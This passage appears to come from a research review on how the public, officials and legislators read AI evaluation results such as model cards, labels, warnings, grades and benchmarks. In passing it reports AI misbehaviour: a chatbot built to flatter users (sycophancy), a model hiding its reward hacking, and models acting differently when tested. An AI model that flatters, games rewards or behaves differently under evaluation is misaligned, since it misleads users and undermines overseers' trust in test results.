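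The memory test showed no significant difference, and participants remembered slightly more from some of the machine-written versions. Only the quiz supports the conclusion that people understood the human summaries better, although Guo and colleagues also cite recall as evidence for it in their discussion. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the quiz questions, and if it based them on the human summaries instead of the abstracts, they would have favoured the human versions.

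People who rated a summary more highly tended to do slightly better on the quiz, perhaps because readers can partly tell whether they have followed a text. Ratings of whether a summary included necessary background were among the best predictors of quiz scores. A good summary of an AI safety test may therefore need to add background that the original leaves out, such as an explanation of why a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does.

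GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well write better summaries. But as with the flow chart of a classifier's errors, readers' ratings alone would not have shown which version they understood better.

Some research on machine-written explanations relies on self-rated understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines explanations that language models write to accompany charts of how an AI system reaches its decisions. The 128 people in its main sample reported their perceived understanding and trust. Neither rating was clearly related to how long people spent on the study (correlations of −0.08 and −0.09). In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who spent longer on the task tended to answer more questions correctly. Spending longer on a text may therefore improve people's understanding without making them feel they understand more.

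### Which facts on a label raise trust

Labels are shorter than cards and are often meant to help people decide whether to use a product. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested which facts on a label matter to patients. They asked 340 people in the United States to imagine that a doctor had recommended an AI smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. For each of 16 pairs of labels, participants chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

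The labels varied in eight ways. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that participants chose a device, in percentage points:

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Adding oversight by a health care provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Adding the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
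| Opt-in instead of opt-out data sharing | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Adding an endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Patients responded to the accuracy figures, but those with high health literacy responded more. High accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people with high health literacy and by 11 points among those with low health literacy. The gap was larger for willingness to use the device, which rose by 21 and 8 points respectively.

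External validation, testing a device on data from outside its original development, made little difference. Specialists consider this one of the most important facts on the label, because a device can be very accurate on the developer's data and much less accurate elsewhere. Participants may not have known what the term meant, or may have assumed that a regulator had already checked. Safety checks had no detectable effect.

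Most of the other changes added good news, such as regulatory approval, and only the accuracy figures clearly showed participants how well the device worked. The experiment therefore shows which statements make people trust a device more, which a company could use to sell a poor one.

In a separate part of the survey, participants rated labels one at a time. In 84% of the ratings they agreed that the label was easy to understand, but Zhu and colleagues did not check this with questions about its content. In 65% they agreed that the label gave them all the information they needed about the device. Yet most labels lacked at least one of four statements that appeared on others, about approval, provider oversight, expert endorsement and benefit over usual care. Adding some of these statements improved the ratings, but many participants were satisfied without them. Nearly four in five participants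 had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public might find the labels harder to understand.

### Whether quality labels improve choices

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use a label when a poor choice costs them money. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, judging whether a patch of skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned them £0.10.

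Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw a score for each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly in ordinary use.

A high score therefore meant different things in different groups. With three bad systems, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good. With nine, only one of four was. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen high-scoring system would be right, and how many more correct answers participants gave per ten decisions when they could see the scores:

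| Bad systems in the pool | High-scoring systems that were good | Chance of a correct answer | Extra correct answers per ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Seeing the scores did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems when they did, which accounts for the extra correct answers. When nine systems were bad, even the high-scoring ones were less likely to be right than people answering alone, who previous studies suggest are right about 55% of the time. Participants in those groups still delegated about a third of their decisions to AI. Apparently many of them did not realize how rare good systems were, although they learned after every decision whether the answer had been correct.

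Another group of 30 people could choose from nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of the data behind each, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They gave about three more correct answers per ten than people who saw only names. They still used AI for only 58% of decisions, although most of them would have earned more by using the good system every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

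The experiment's conditions favoured labels more than everyday conditions would. Participants had to answer every question about the instructions correctly before they could begin, so the experiment shows what people do with a label once they understand it. The scores were also honest and covered every system. Outside the experiment, companies can choose which results to publish, and Erlei and colleagues note that sellers often reveal good news and withhold bad news.

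There is little evidence from outside such experiments. In the closest example, Liang and colleagues added fuller cards to models on Hugging Face and found no clear effect on downloads.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A label can also change what people think of a system without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Developers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to flatter and agree with users, and some test for it.

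The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- "This chatbot is AI", followed by a warning that it might take the user's side even if the user is mistaken.
- The second message with an added warning that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective and made them less likely to say they would use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.11, about 54% of people who saw the warning would rate the chatbot below the average of those who saw no label, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing.

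Neither warning significantly changed how strongly participants believed they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling that the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that they have been influenced themselves.

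The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest meaningful effect. The strongest warning reduced participants' belief that they were right by an estimated 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so a meaningful reduction is still possible. The same warning lowered perceived objectivity by a similar amount, 0.11, so the trial does not clearly show that warnings change opinions more than influence. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is stronger for repairing the relationship, where the interval for the strongest warning excludes a meaningful improvement.

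Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the trial could not measure how much the flattery influenced them, and so how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier experiments found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict than non-flattering chatbots do. On current evidence, a developer that finds sycophancy in its tests would do better to change the model than to rely on a warning to protect users.

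### Grades and rankings

Grades and rankings reduce results even further, to a letter, a colour or a position in a list. The closest evidence on how people read AI grades and rankings comes from *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 16 people about labels for AI models. The labels resembled the EU's energy labels for household appliances, with coloured ratings for qualities such as accuracy, power use and robustness, and an overall rating that combined them.

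Interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. But many were unsure what the ratings meant. Some could not tell how much each quality contributed to the overall rating, and one asked what a green rating meant for him. The colours showed how a model compared with others, so a green rating did not mean the model was good enough for a particular purpose.

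The term "robustness" was particularly confusing. On these labels it meant that a model still works when someone has deliberately altered its input to fool it, but one interviewee thought it meant that the model rarely "hallucinates", or makes things up. This kind of mistake can go unnoticed with a simple label, because a reader who misunderstands the word can still easily compare two ratings.

Members of the public would probably struggle more than the 16 interviewees, 11 of whom had at least basic experience of building machine-learning models. Nobody without any understanding of AI applied to take part. Fischer had also helped to develop the labels, and five interviewees had previously worked with one of the researchers, which may have made them view the idea more favourably. The study did not test how often people misread a label, and it counted remarks rather than people.

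The interviews also suggest that a label draws attention to whatever it includes. People talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label than when describing what they needed from AI. The choice of categories may therefore matter as much as the grades. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research on warnings which finds that the colour red makes a risk seem greater.

Evidence that trust labels increase people's trust in AI systems is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite one experiment that found an increase and another that found none. Their interviewees mostly wanted an independent authority to issue the labels but disagreed on who that should be. Nearly half worried that the authority might be biased or open to manipulation.

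Grades have changed behaviour in other fields. In their review of this research, Erlei and colleagues report that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to those with better grades. Published report cards on health care also affected patients' choices, but encouraged providers to select patients who would make their results look better. An AI developer might similarly concentrate on the tests that count towards a grade. AI models are also harder to grade than restaurants, because inspectors can visit the kitchen that serves customers, but a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

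None of these studies tested how readers interpret a published ranking of AI companies or models. Two prominent examples are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades for their safety practices, and Gray Swan's tracker, which compares how models behave in its safety tests. It is unclear whether anyone has tested how well readers understand either one.

The results on simpler labels suggest that such a test should check whether a ranking misleads readers about the gaps between models and the safety of the top one. Suppose three models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 40% of test runs. A list that shows only their order makes the gap between first and second look the same as the gap between second and third. The list would look the same if the figures were 30%, 31% and 32%, and a reader might still assume that the top model was safe.

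## What officials and advocates say about using AI evaluations

Few participants in the experiments on cards and labels were policymakers or their advisers. Other researchers have interviewed and surveyed officials, policy staff and campaigners, mostly in the United States. The answers show what these groups want from AI evaluations and how well informed they feel. They don't show whether these groups understand the results, because none of the researchers gave participants a test result and checked how they interpreted it.

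### Four worries about model cards

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who inform AI policy or campaign on it. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and 16 of the 19 were in the United States. In hour-long sessions in 2023, participants said what they would want to know about an AI system. They then chose a type of document that companies publish, such as Google's model cards or Microsoft's Transparency Notes, and commented on a completed example as they read it.

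Participants considered these documents valuable, but they described four barriers to using them to protect the people whom AI systems affect.

One barrier is that companies write the documents to suit their own needs and treat affected people as a secondary audience. Model cards often focus on accuracy, which may have little to do with the harm people fear. As one researcher put it, "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Someone worried about face recognition needs to know who will use it and on whom, which they cannot learn from a test of the model alone. Another participant noticed that Meta's explanation of the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wondered whether Meta had picked the most harmless ones.

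Participants also expected companies to publish documents about their most polished, lowest-risk models and withhold documents about more troubling models. Companies have a legal reason to do this, since describing a harmful use shows that they knew about it. Researchers and campaigners might then spend their limited time on the documented models while the riskier ones escape scrutiny. Several participants wanted companies to publish documents about unfinished models, while criticism could still change the design.

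Another worry was that policymakers rely too much on transparency. One researcher called it the least controversial demand and the least likely to make companies change anything. Publishing a list of harms might make them seem normal. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on software that detects sentiment in text thought the software's limitations were so serious that disclosing them did not justify selling it.

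A 2019 Idaho law shows how transparency can become the easy compromise. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes the bill, which covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original version required evidence that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that there was a bias problem, the sponsor dropped this requirement but kept one for public access to information about the software. The legislature passed the weaker bill unanimously.

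The fourth barrier concerns responsibility. Microsoft's Transparency Note mentions "the choices system owners can make" in its opening lines. One participant took this to mean that using the system wisely was the customer's job, and wanted Microsoft to explain its own choices instead. Participants suspected that such wording is more about protecting the company from liability than protecting people from harm.

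Kawakami and colleagues argue that these barriers could shift power towards the companies that write the documents. In older industries such as pharmaceuticals, regulation generally came first, and companies then used documents to show compliance. AI companies developed model cards and similar documents before most regulation existed, and lawmakers are now adopting some of them. Whoever designs a form chooses its questions. If lawmakers make the form compulsory, campaigners who think it omits the main harm have to argue against an official standard. One participant thought companies publish these documents partly to prevent stronger regulation.

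The interview participants believe that companies publish results selectively, but their belief is weaker evidence than a record of what companies do. Developers now publish long system cards for their most capable models, sometimes with unflattering results, such as Google's finding that one training run led a model to hide more of its reward hacking. This makes the worry less convincing for those models, although outsiders still cannot tell what a company has left out.

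The sample may even have been too favourable to companies. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to take part in research funded by a technology company.

### Why a bad score counts for more than a good one

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States how they use benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and none was an elected official.

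Participants in all three fields used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research, beating the previous best score was often enough, and one participant said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't. People working on products or policy had to decide whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose. One policy researcher said this requires knowing what a system can do in absolute terms, but that a benchmark mostly shows which of two systems is better.

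Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A drop in a score could prompt developers to look for a mistake, and one engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A good score was rarely enough to get a model released. One software developer had never seen a benchmark decide whether a launch went ahead.

This asymmetry makes sense because a benchmark is usually easier than the job. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. If a model gets only 45% on simple multiple-choice questions about the rules, the city can reject it, because residents' questions will be harder. A model that gets 90% could still fail when residents leave out important facts or describe situations that the test did not cover. The city would also need to know how serious the remaining errors are and how often its own staff make them. One of Hardy and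 colleagues' participants pointed out that a score of 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark, which may sound too low to rely on, would be very good if human lawyers scored 60%.

Similarly, if a model gives dangerous instructions during a safety test, officials know that it can do so, but a refusal does not prove that it cannot. A bad result alone may therefore justify delaying a release, while approval needs further evidence, such as trials with real users or an outside audit.

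The evidence that policymakers use benchmarks in this way is thin. Only three participants worked in policy, and the remarks about debugging and halted projects came from people in product and research. The researchers' coding of the transcripts also suggests that benchmarks matter more than their conclusion implies. They tagged 10 passages as describing a decision that followed directly from a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and only 2 as describing no influence. They counted passages rather than people, and did not separate good scores from bad ones.

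### What policy staff ask for

In early 2026, while developing Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people in policy roles. Two ran evaluations at a North American government agency, one led an evaluation team at a European agency, one assisted an EU politician and one was head of policy at a non-profit.

All five said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. All five also cared about who had reported a score, especially whether it was the developer or someone independent. Policy staff were the main group to ask whether a report gave enough background to interpret the score.

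The researchers responded with a summary view that gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended audience in plain language. One participant called the time it saved "huge". But the researchers recruited the five participants through their own networks, and three of them work on evaluations for a living. An aide who handles AI along with farming and transport would probably need more help.

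### How well informed officials feel

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Over the two years, 52% disagreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% agreed, though another part of the paper gives the first figure as 54%. Most officials (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

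Many of them still supported policies that depend on evaluations. About 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favoured auditing hiring systems for bias. Officials can reasonably want an audit they could not interpret alone, just as people want bridges inspected for safety, but they will then depend heavily on the auditor's summary.

The survey question measured confidence, which Saha and colleagues found to be a poor guide to knowledge when they tested people on fairness rules. Some officials who felt informed may therefore know less than some who did not. The question also covered AI decisions in general, so an official could feel ready to choose a chatbot for the town's website and still be unable to follow a system card. The later survey took place about six months after ChatGPT's release, so the figures may be out of date. They also may not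 apply to state or federal officials.

The evidence on state legislators is even older. Jacobson and colleagues published their study of partisanship in 2026, but they surveyed legislators between December 2021 and early 2022, as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment with them. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Offices interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

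The reported results mainly concern opinions rather than preparedness. For example, 65% of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately, and 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Support for that law did not differ significantly between the parties.

Respondents also said whom policymakers should listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average among seven groups. This suggests that both parties might listen to a university's evaluation when they would not both listen to a company's report, although a survey ranking is weak evidence of whom legislators will listen to when considering a bill.

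### Congress and its staff

More recent surveys of national policymakers cover their sources of information and their preferences, but apparently not their understanding of AI evaluations. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Some staff may therefore learn about a system card from a chatbot's summary, and their understanding of the results would then depend partly on how well the chatbot explains them.

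In another survey on regulation, 57% of congressional aides preferred a combination of federal and state rules to a single federal mandate (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026). This result doesn't show whether the aides had read any AI evaluations.

Accounts from people who train or advise congressional staff suggest that staff vary widely in how much they know about AI. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer from the POPVOX Foundation says some staff are very comfortable with AI tools and others have never touched them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides often come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Hammond's organisation runs a fellowship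 that trains such staff, so he may hear mostly from offices that need help.

Transformer reports that company briefings fill much of the gap. Congress created its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and abolished it in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports. The committees that requested them received the full versions, and summaries were available to every member. A team in the Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of this work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

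Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that legislators benefit from a broker who helps them understand "what they're not being told". Any document that a company writes about itself can leave things out. A clearer card can help an aide understand the results it includes, but an independent adviser can also point out which tests are missing.

Better evidence on officials will be difficult to collect. *Regulating AI* (2026) analysed reports by state AI committees but includes no interviews with state officials, because officials are hard to recruit. Committee reports show what members agreed to publish, but not what any of them understood or privately thought.

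### Documents written for policymakers

Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, propose short, plain-language model cards for policymakers. Each card would cover at least six subjects:

- why the developer created the model;
- where its data came from;
- how it performed in tests before and after release;
- its known limitations, risks and biases;
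- its likely effects on society;
- how it compares with similar models from other countries.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, would write a template. Federal agencies would adapt it to their needs, and companies would mostly use it voluntarily, with public recognition as an incentive.

Brooks and colleagues argue that existing cards can leave out what policymakers need, citing one for a model trained on images and captions from the internet. The card told users that a filter "strongly reduces" the chance of seeing harmful content, but did not mention a check in which the filter caught only four of twelve harmful items. The omission would matter to a legislator, but the figure may not apply to that model, because the footnote cites a 2021 post about a different dataset from the one named in the model's title.

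They also rewrite part of Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 model. Meta calls the model an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". The new version says that the model uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text. This is easier to read, but it leaves out the amount of training data and the fact that Meta tuned some versions for helpfulness and safety. Neither passage contains a test result, so the example does not show how a policy card would explain one. The proposed section on performance would include precision, recall and robustness, and the studies of other cards and labels suggest that these terms may confuse readers.

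In the section on society, Brooks and colleagues would let companies as well as agencies decide how to analyse a model's wider effects. This again raises the concern about power, because a company could use a document meant to inform lawmakers to present its preferred view of those effects.

Brooks and colleagues do not report testing their card on policymakers. In the closest experiment, the Impact Assessment Card helped compliance experts write better recommendations about supermarket systems.

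The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* is a guide to the cards that Reuel and colleagues developed. It advises policymakers to treat a developer's score as a claim and to check who produced it, how fully the developer documented it and whether anyone independent has tested the model. This is good advice, and it matches what the policy staff asked for in interviews. The guide does not report a reader test either.

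The guide presents four "signals" as answers to policy questions, but Reuel and colleagues' paper defines some of them more narrowly:

| Signal | Question in the guide | What the signal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could an outsider verify the claim? | Whether the report includes a few basic test settings |
| Completeness | Did anyone evaluate the relevant risks? | How many of 28 documentation fields have been filled in for a benchmark |
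| Provenance and risk | Who ran the test, and what risk does it concern? | The evaluator's stated relationship to the developer, and the benchmark's risk labels |
| Comparability | Can a reader compare two models on this benchmark? | Whether results for the same model differ between test set-ups or organisations |

The completeness signal is the easiest to misread. It averages 93% for 64 of the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, which means that the descriptions of those benchmarks are almost complete. A policymaker who relied on the guide's question might conclude that testers had covered nearly all the relevant risks, but a model could score that highly without any safety tests.

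Blank entries could cause a similar mistake. The guide tells policymakers that a blank means "not reported" and that the absence of a safety evaluation is a finding in itself. But Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not contain every published result, so a developer might have described dozens of safety tests in a system card that nobody has added. The guide's suggested wording limits the claim to results "in the corpus", meaning the database, but a legislator repeating the claim in a speech could easily omit that limit. Researchers could test the guide by showing aides a blank entry, asking whether the developer had tested the model for safety, and checking whether the aides recognize that they cannot tell.

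## Experiments on whether evidence moves legislators and officials

Interviews and surveys show what officials say they want from evaluations, but not how they respond to evidence. Researchers have tested this by giving information to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with others. One of these trials was about AI policy, but it measured only whether legislative offices took an interest. Trials in other fields measured officials' beliefs, how they interpreted figures and, in two cases, the policies they adopted.

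### Emails to state legislators about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two themes, one stressing the ethical and social effects of AI and the other economic and technological competition. The content was:

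| Content | What the email offered |
|---|---|
| Story | A narrative, such as police wrongly arresting Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing rivalry between the US and China |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
| Background (control) | Basic information about the think tank, with a link to its website |

The emails also invited offices to a webinar for state legislators that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The theme made no difference either, and they add in a summary for an LSE blog that this was true in both parties.

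These percentages are relative to the control group, and neither the abstract nor the blog summary gives the share of control offices that engaged. If 5% did, expert information raised the share to 6.4% and stories raised it to 6.7%, or 14 and 17 more offices per 1,000. If 20% did, the gains were 56 and 68 offices per 1,000. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, a similar Danish experiment with more than 6,000 candidates for office, 26.9% opened a report when the invitation highlighted statistics and 26.5% when it highlighted public opinion. But those reports were tailored to the candidates, so the American rate could have been much lower.

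The control email also makes the result harder to interpret because it linked to an organisation's website, while the others offered a particular story or fact sheet. Part of the increase may have occurred because people prefer to click on something specific.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, possibly because they had more time to read the email. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more. The legislatures with the fewest resources engaged less, though they probably had the most to gain from outside information.

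A click does not show that anyone understood the material or that it affected a bill or a vote. An aide could have opened the story about Robert Williams and never mentioned it to the legislator. The story also shows only that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, whereas an evaluation would measure how often it does. An email about one striking failure might therefore attract as many readers as one about an error rate but give them less information about the risk.

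The trial also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to many offices and most states had little experience of regulating it. Since offices in less experienced states were more likely to engage, the same emails might get a weaker response now. The parties' similar responses may not last either. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan, but notes that later developments raise the question of whether it will become more polarised.

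Legislators may not change what they do even when experts give them information directly. *Limits of Lobbying* (Zelizer, 2023) discusses two earlier studies, neither of which found that policy expertise alone reliably changed legislators' behaviour. In one, lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's position only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, not when they met in the capitol building.

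### A policy that mayors adopted

The most direct evidence that research can change an official decision comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention organised by the national confederation of municipalities. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. The mayors who attended also saw a template letter and received a printed summary.

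Interviewers called the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent such reminders. The interviewers did not know which mayors had received an invitation. They reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may already have cared more about tax collection than the rest. To avoid this bias, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of attending. Attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. Being invited raised it by about 4 points, or one more municipality using reminders for roughly every 25 mayors invited.

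This is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

It is also unclear how much the research findings mattered. Mayors who attended, and their tax officials, later gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work, which suggests that the findings reached the people who run the tax office. The session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying on time, so it probably did more than remind mayors that tax collection matters. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked just as well.

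The delivery method may also have mattered. Mayors who missed the session later received an email with a link to the summary, and relatively few clicked on it. Emailing officials a link to a published AI evaluation is more like that email than like the session.

### How officials weigh uncertain results

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. The officials could then give up some of their tickets in a prize lottery to learn what a study had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most changed their predictions after seeing the result, but about a quarter did not.

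The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not as much as the difference in size justified. One study from Colombia had almost 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under the researchers' assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

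Participants first predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how sure they were. They then saw hypothetical study results, some better than they had predicted and some worse, and made a new prediction. The researchers expressed the change as a weight, *k*:

new prediction = old prediction + *k* × (study result − old prediction)

Someone who ignores the study has a *k* of 0, and someone who adopts its result completely has a *k* of 1. Under the standard statistical rule, *k* depends on how uncertain the person and the study each are:

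*k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the official's belief and the study result are equally uncertain, *k* is 0.5 and the new prediction should be 3. If the variance of the study result is three times that of the official's belief, *k* is 0.25 and the new prediction should be 2.5.

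Participants departed from this rule by moving further towards good news than bad news and by paying too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical participant who had seen six new studies would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone who followed the rule. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

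Participants' responses to good and bad news differed significantly in most of the main tests, but the effect of interval width was significant in only one of three. Only 55% of the estimated weights were between 0 and 1, so many participants either moved away from the evidence or overshot it. In the Brazilian experiment, officials showed no sign of responding more to good news, although the estimate for the larger studies was imprecise.

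Participants also seemed to take uncertainty more seriously when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. A survey that only asks officials what they believe may therefore understate how cautious they would be in practice.

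The study found no evidence that policymakers were more biased than researchers. However, policymakers started with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes. Many local US officials say they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, but officials who do feel sure may be harder to inform.

People responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An AI evaluation report could easily include "no dangerous answers in 100 attempts" next to the interval, since officials may find it easier to see that 100 is a small number than to interpret an upper limit of 3%.

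Officials can also give too much weight to sample size. Nakajima (2021) asked US state and local education officials to choose between research studies with different features. The officials preferred larger studies and those from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies, which are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect. Officials might be impressed by an AI benchmark with 10,000 questions without asking whether the questions measure the right thing.

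### When politicians misread a simple table

The Brazilian officials had little reason to want a childhood programme to fail. Politicians often do have a preferred answer, and motivated reasoning is the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports it. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested for it among 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of those they had contacted. Some of the councillors saw this table and had to say which school performed better:

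| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 |
| School B | 47 | 9 |

School A has more satisfied parents, but School B has a higher share of satisfied parents, 84% (47 of 56) compared with 77% (107 of 139). For other councillors, the researchers replaced the letters with "public school" and "private school". They also swapped the figures for some councillors, so that each kind of school sometimes came out ahead. A second experiment used road maintenance instead of schools. Danish politicians have long disagreed about whether private companies should provide public services, and the councillors had already given their views.

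When the labels were neutral letters, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. With the public and private labels, 84% to 98% chose correctly when the answer fitted their views most closely, and 38% to 61% did when it contradicted them most strongly. The lowest figure, 38%, is below the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens gave broadly similar results.

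In a third experiment, more evidence did not reduce the influence of councillors' prior views. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery or injury, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. The influence of prior views tended to grow with longer tables, contrary to what Baekgaard and colleagues expected, but the increase was significant in only one comparison, between one and five rows when the private provider was better.

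One likely reason for the mistakes is that the correct answer requires a calculation. A councillor who favours School A can stop at 107 against 47, while one who dislikes that answer has a reason to keep calculating. Legislators could read AI test results the same way. With the weapons filter, for example, they could stop at whichever figure suited them, the 83% of flags that are wrong or the 4% of harmless requests that it flags.

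The experiments may exaggerate how often politicians get the facts wrong in real decisions. Councillors knew that the figures were fictitious and that nothing depended on their answers, so some may have used the question to express a general opinion about private schools. In a council meeting, an opponent or a civil servant could point out the mistake. But politicians can resist evidence without misreading it. Christensen and Moynihan note in a summary of their research that people also play down the importance of information that does not support the conclusion they want.

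### Summaries for health policymakers

Health researchers have long written short evidence summaries for policymakers, similar to the cards that AI researchers now propose. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018) screened more than 10,000 publications for *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* and found only six randomised trials of such summaries. They conclude that the summaries made little or no difference to the use of evidence in decisions, and that results on understanding were mixed.

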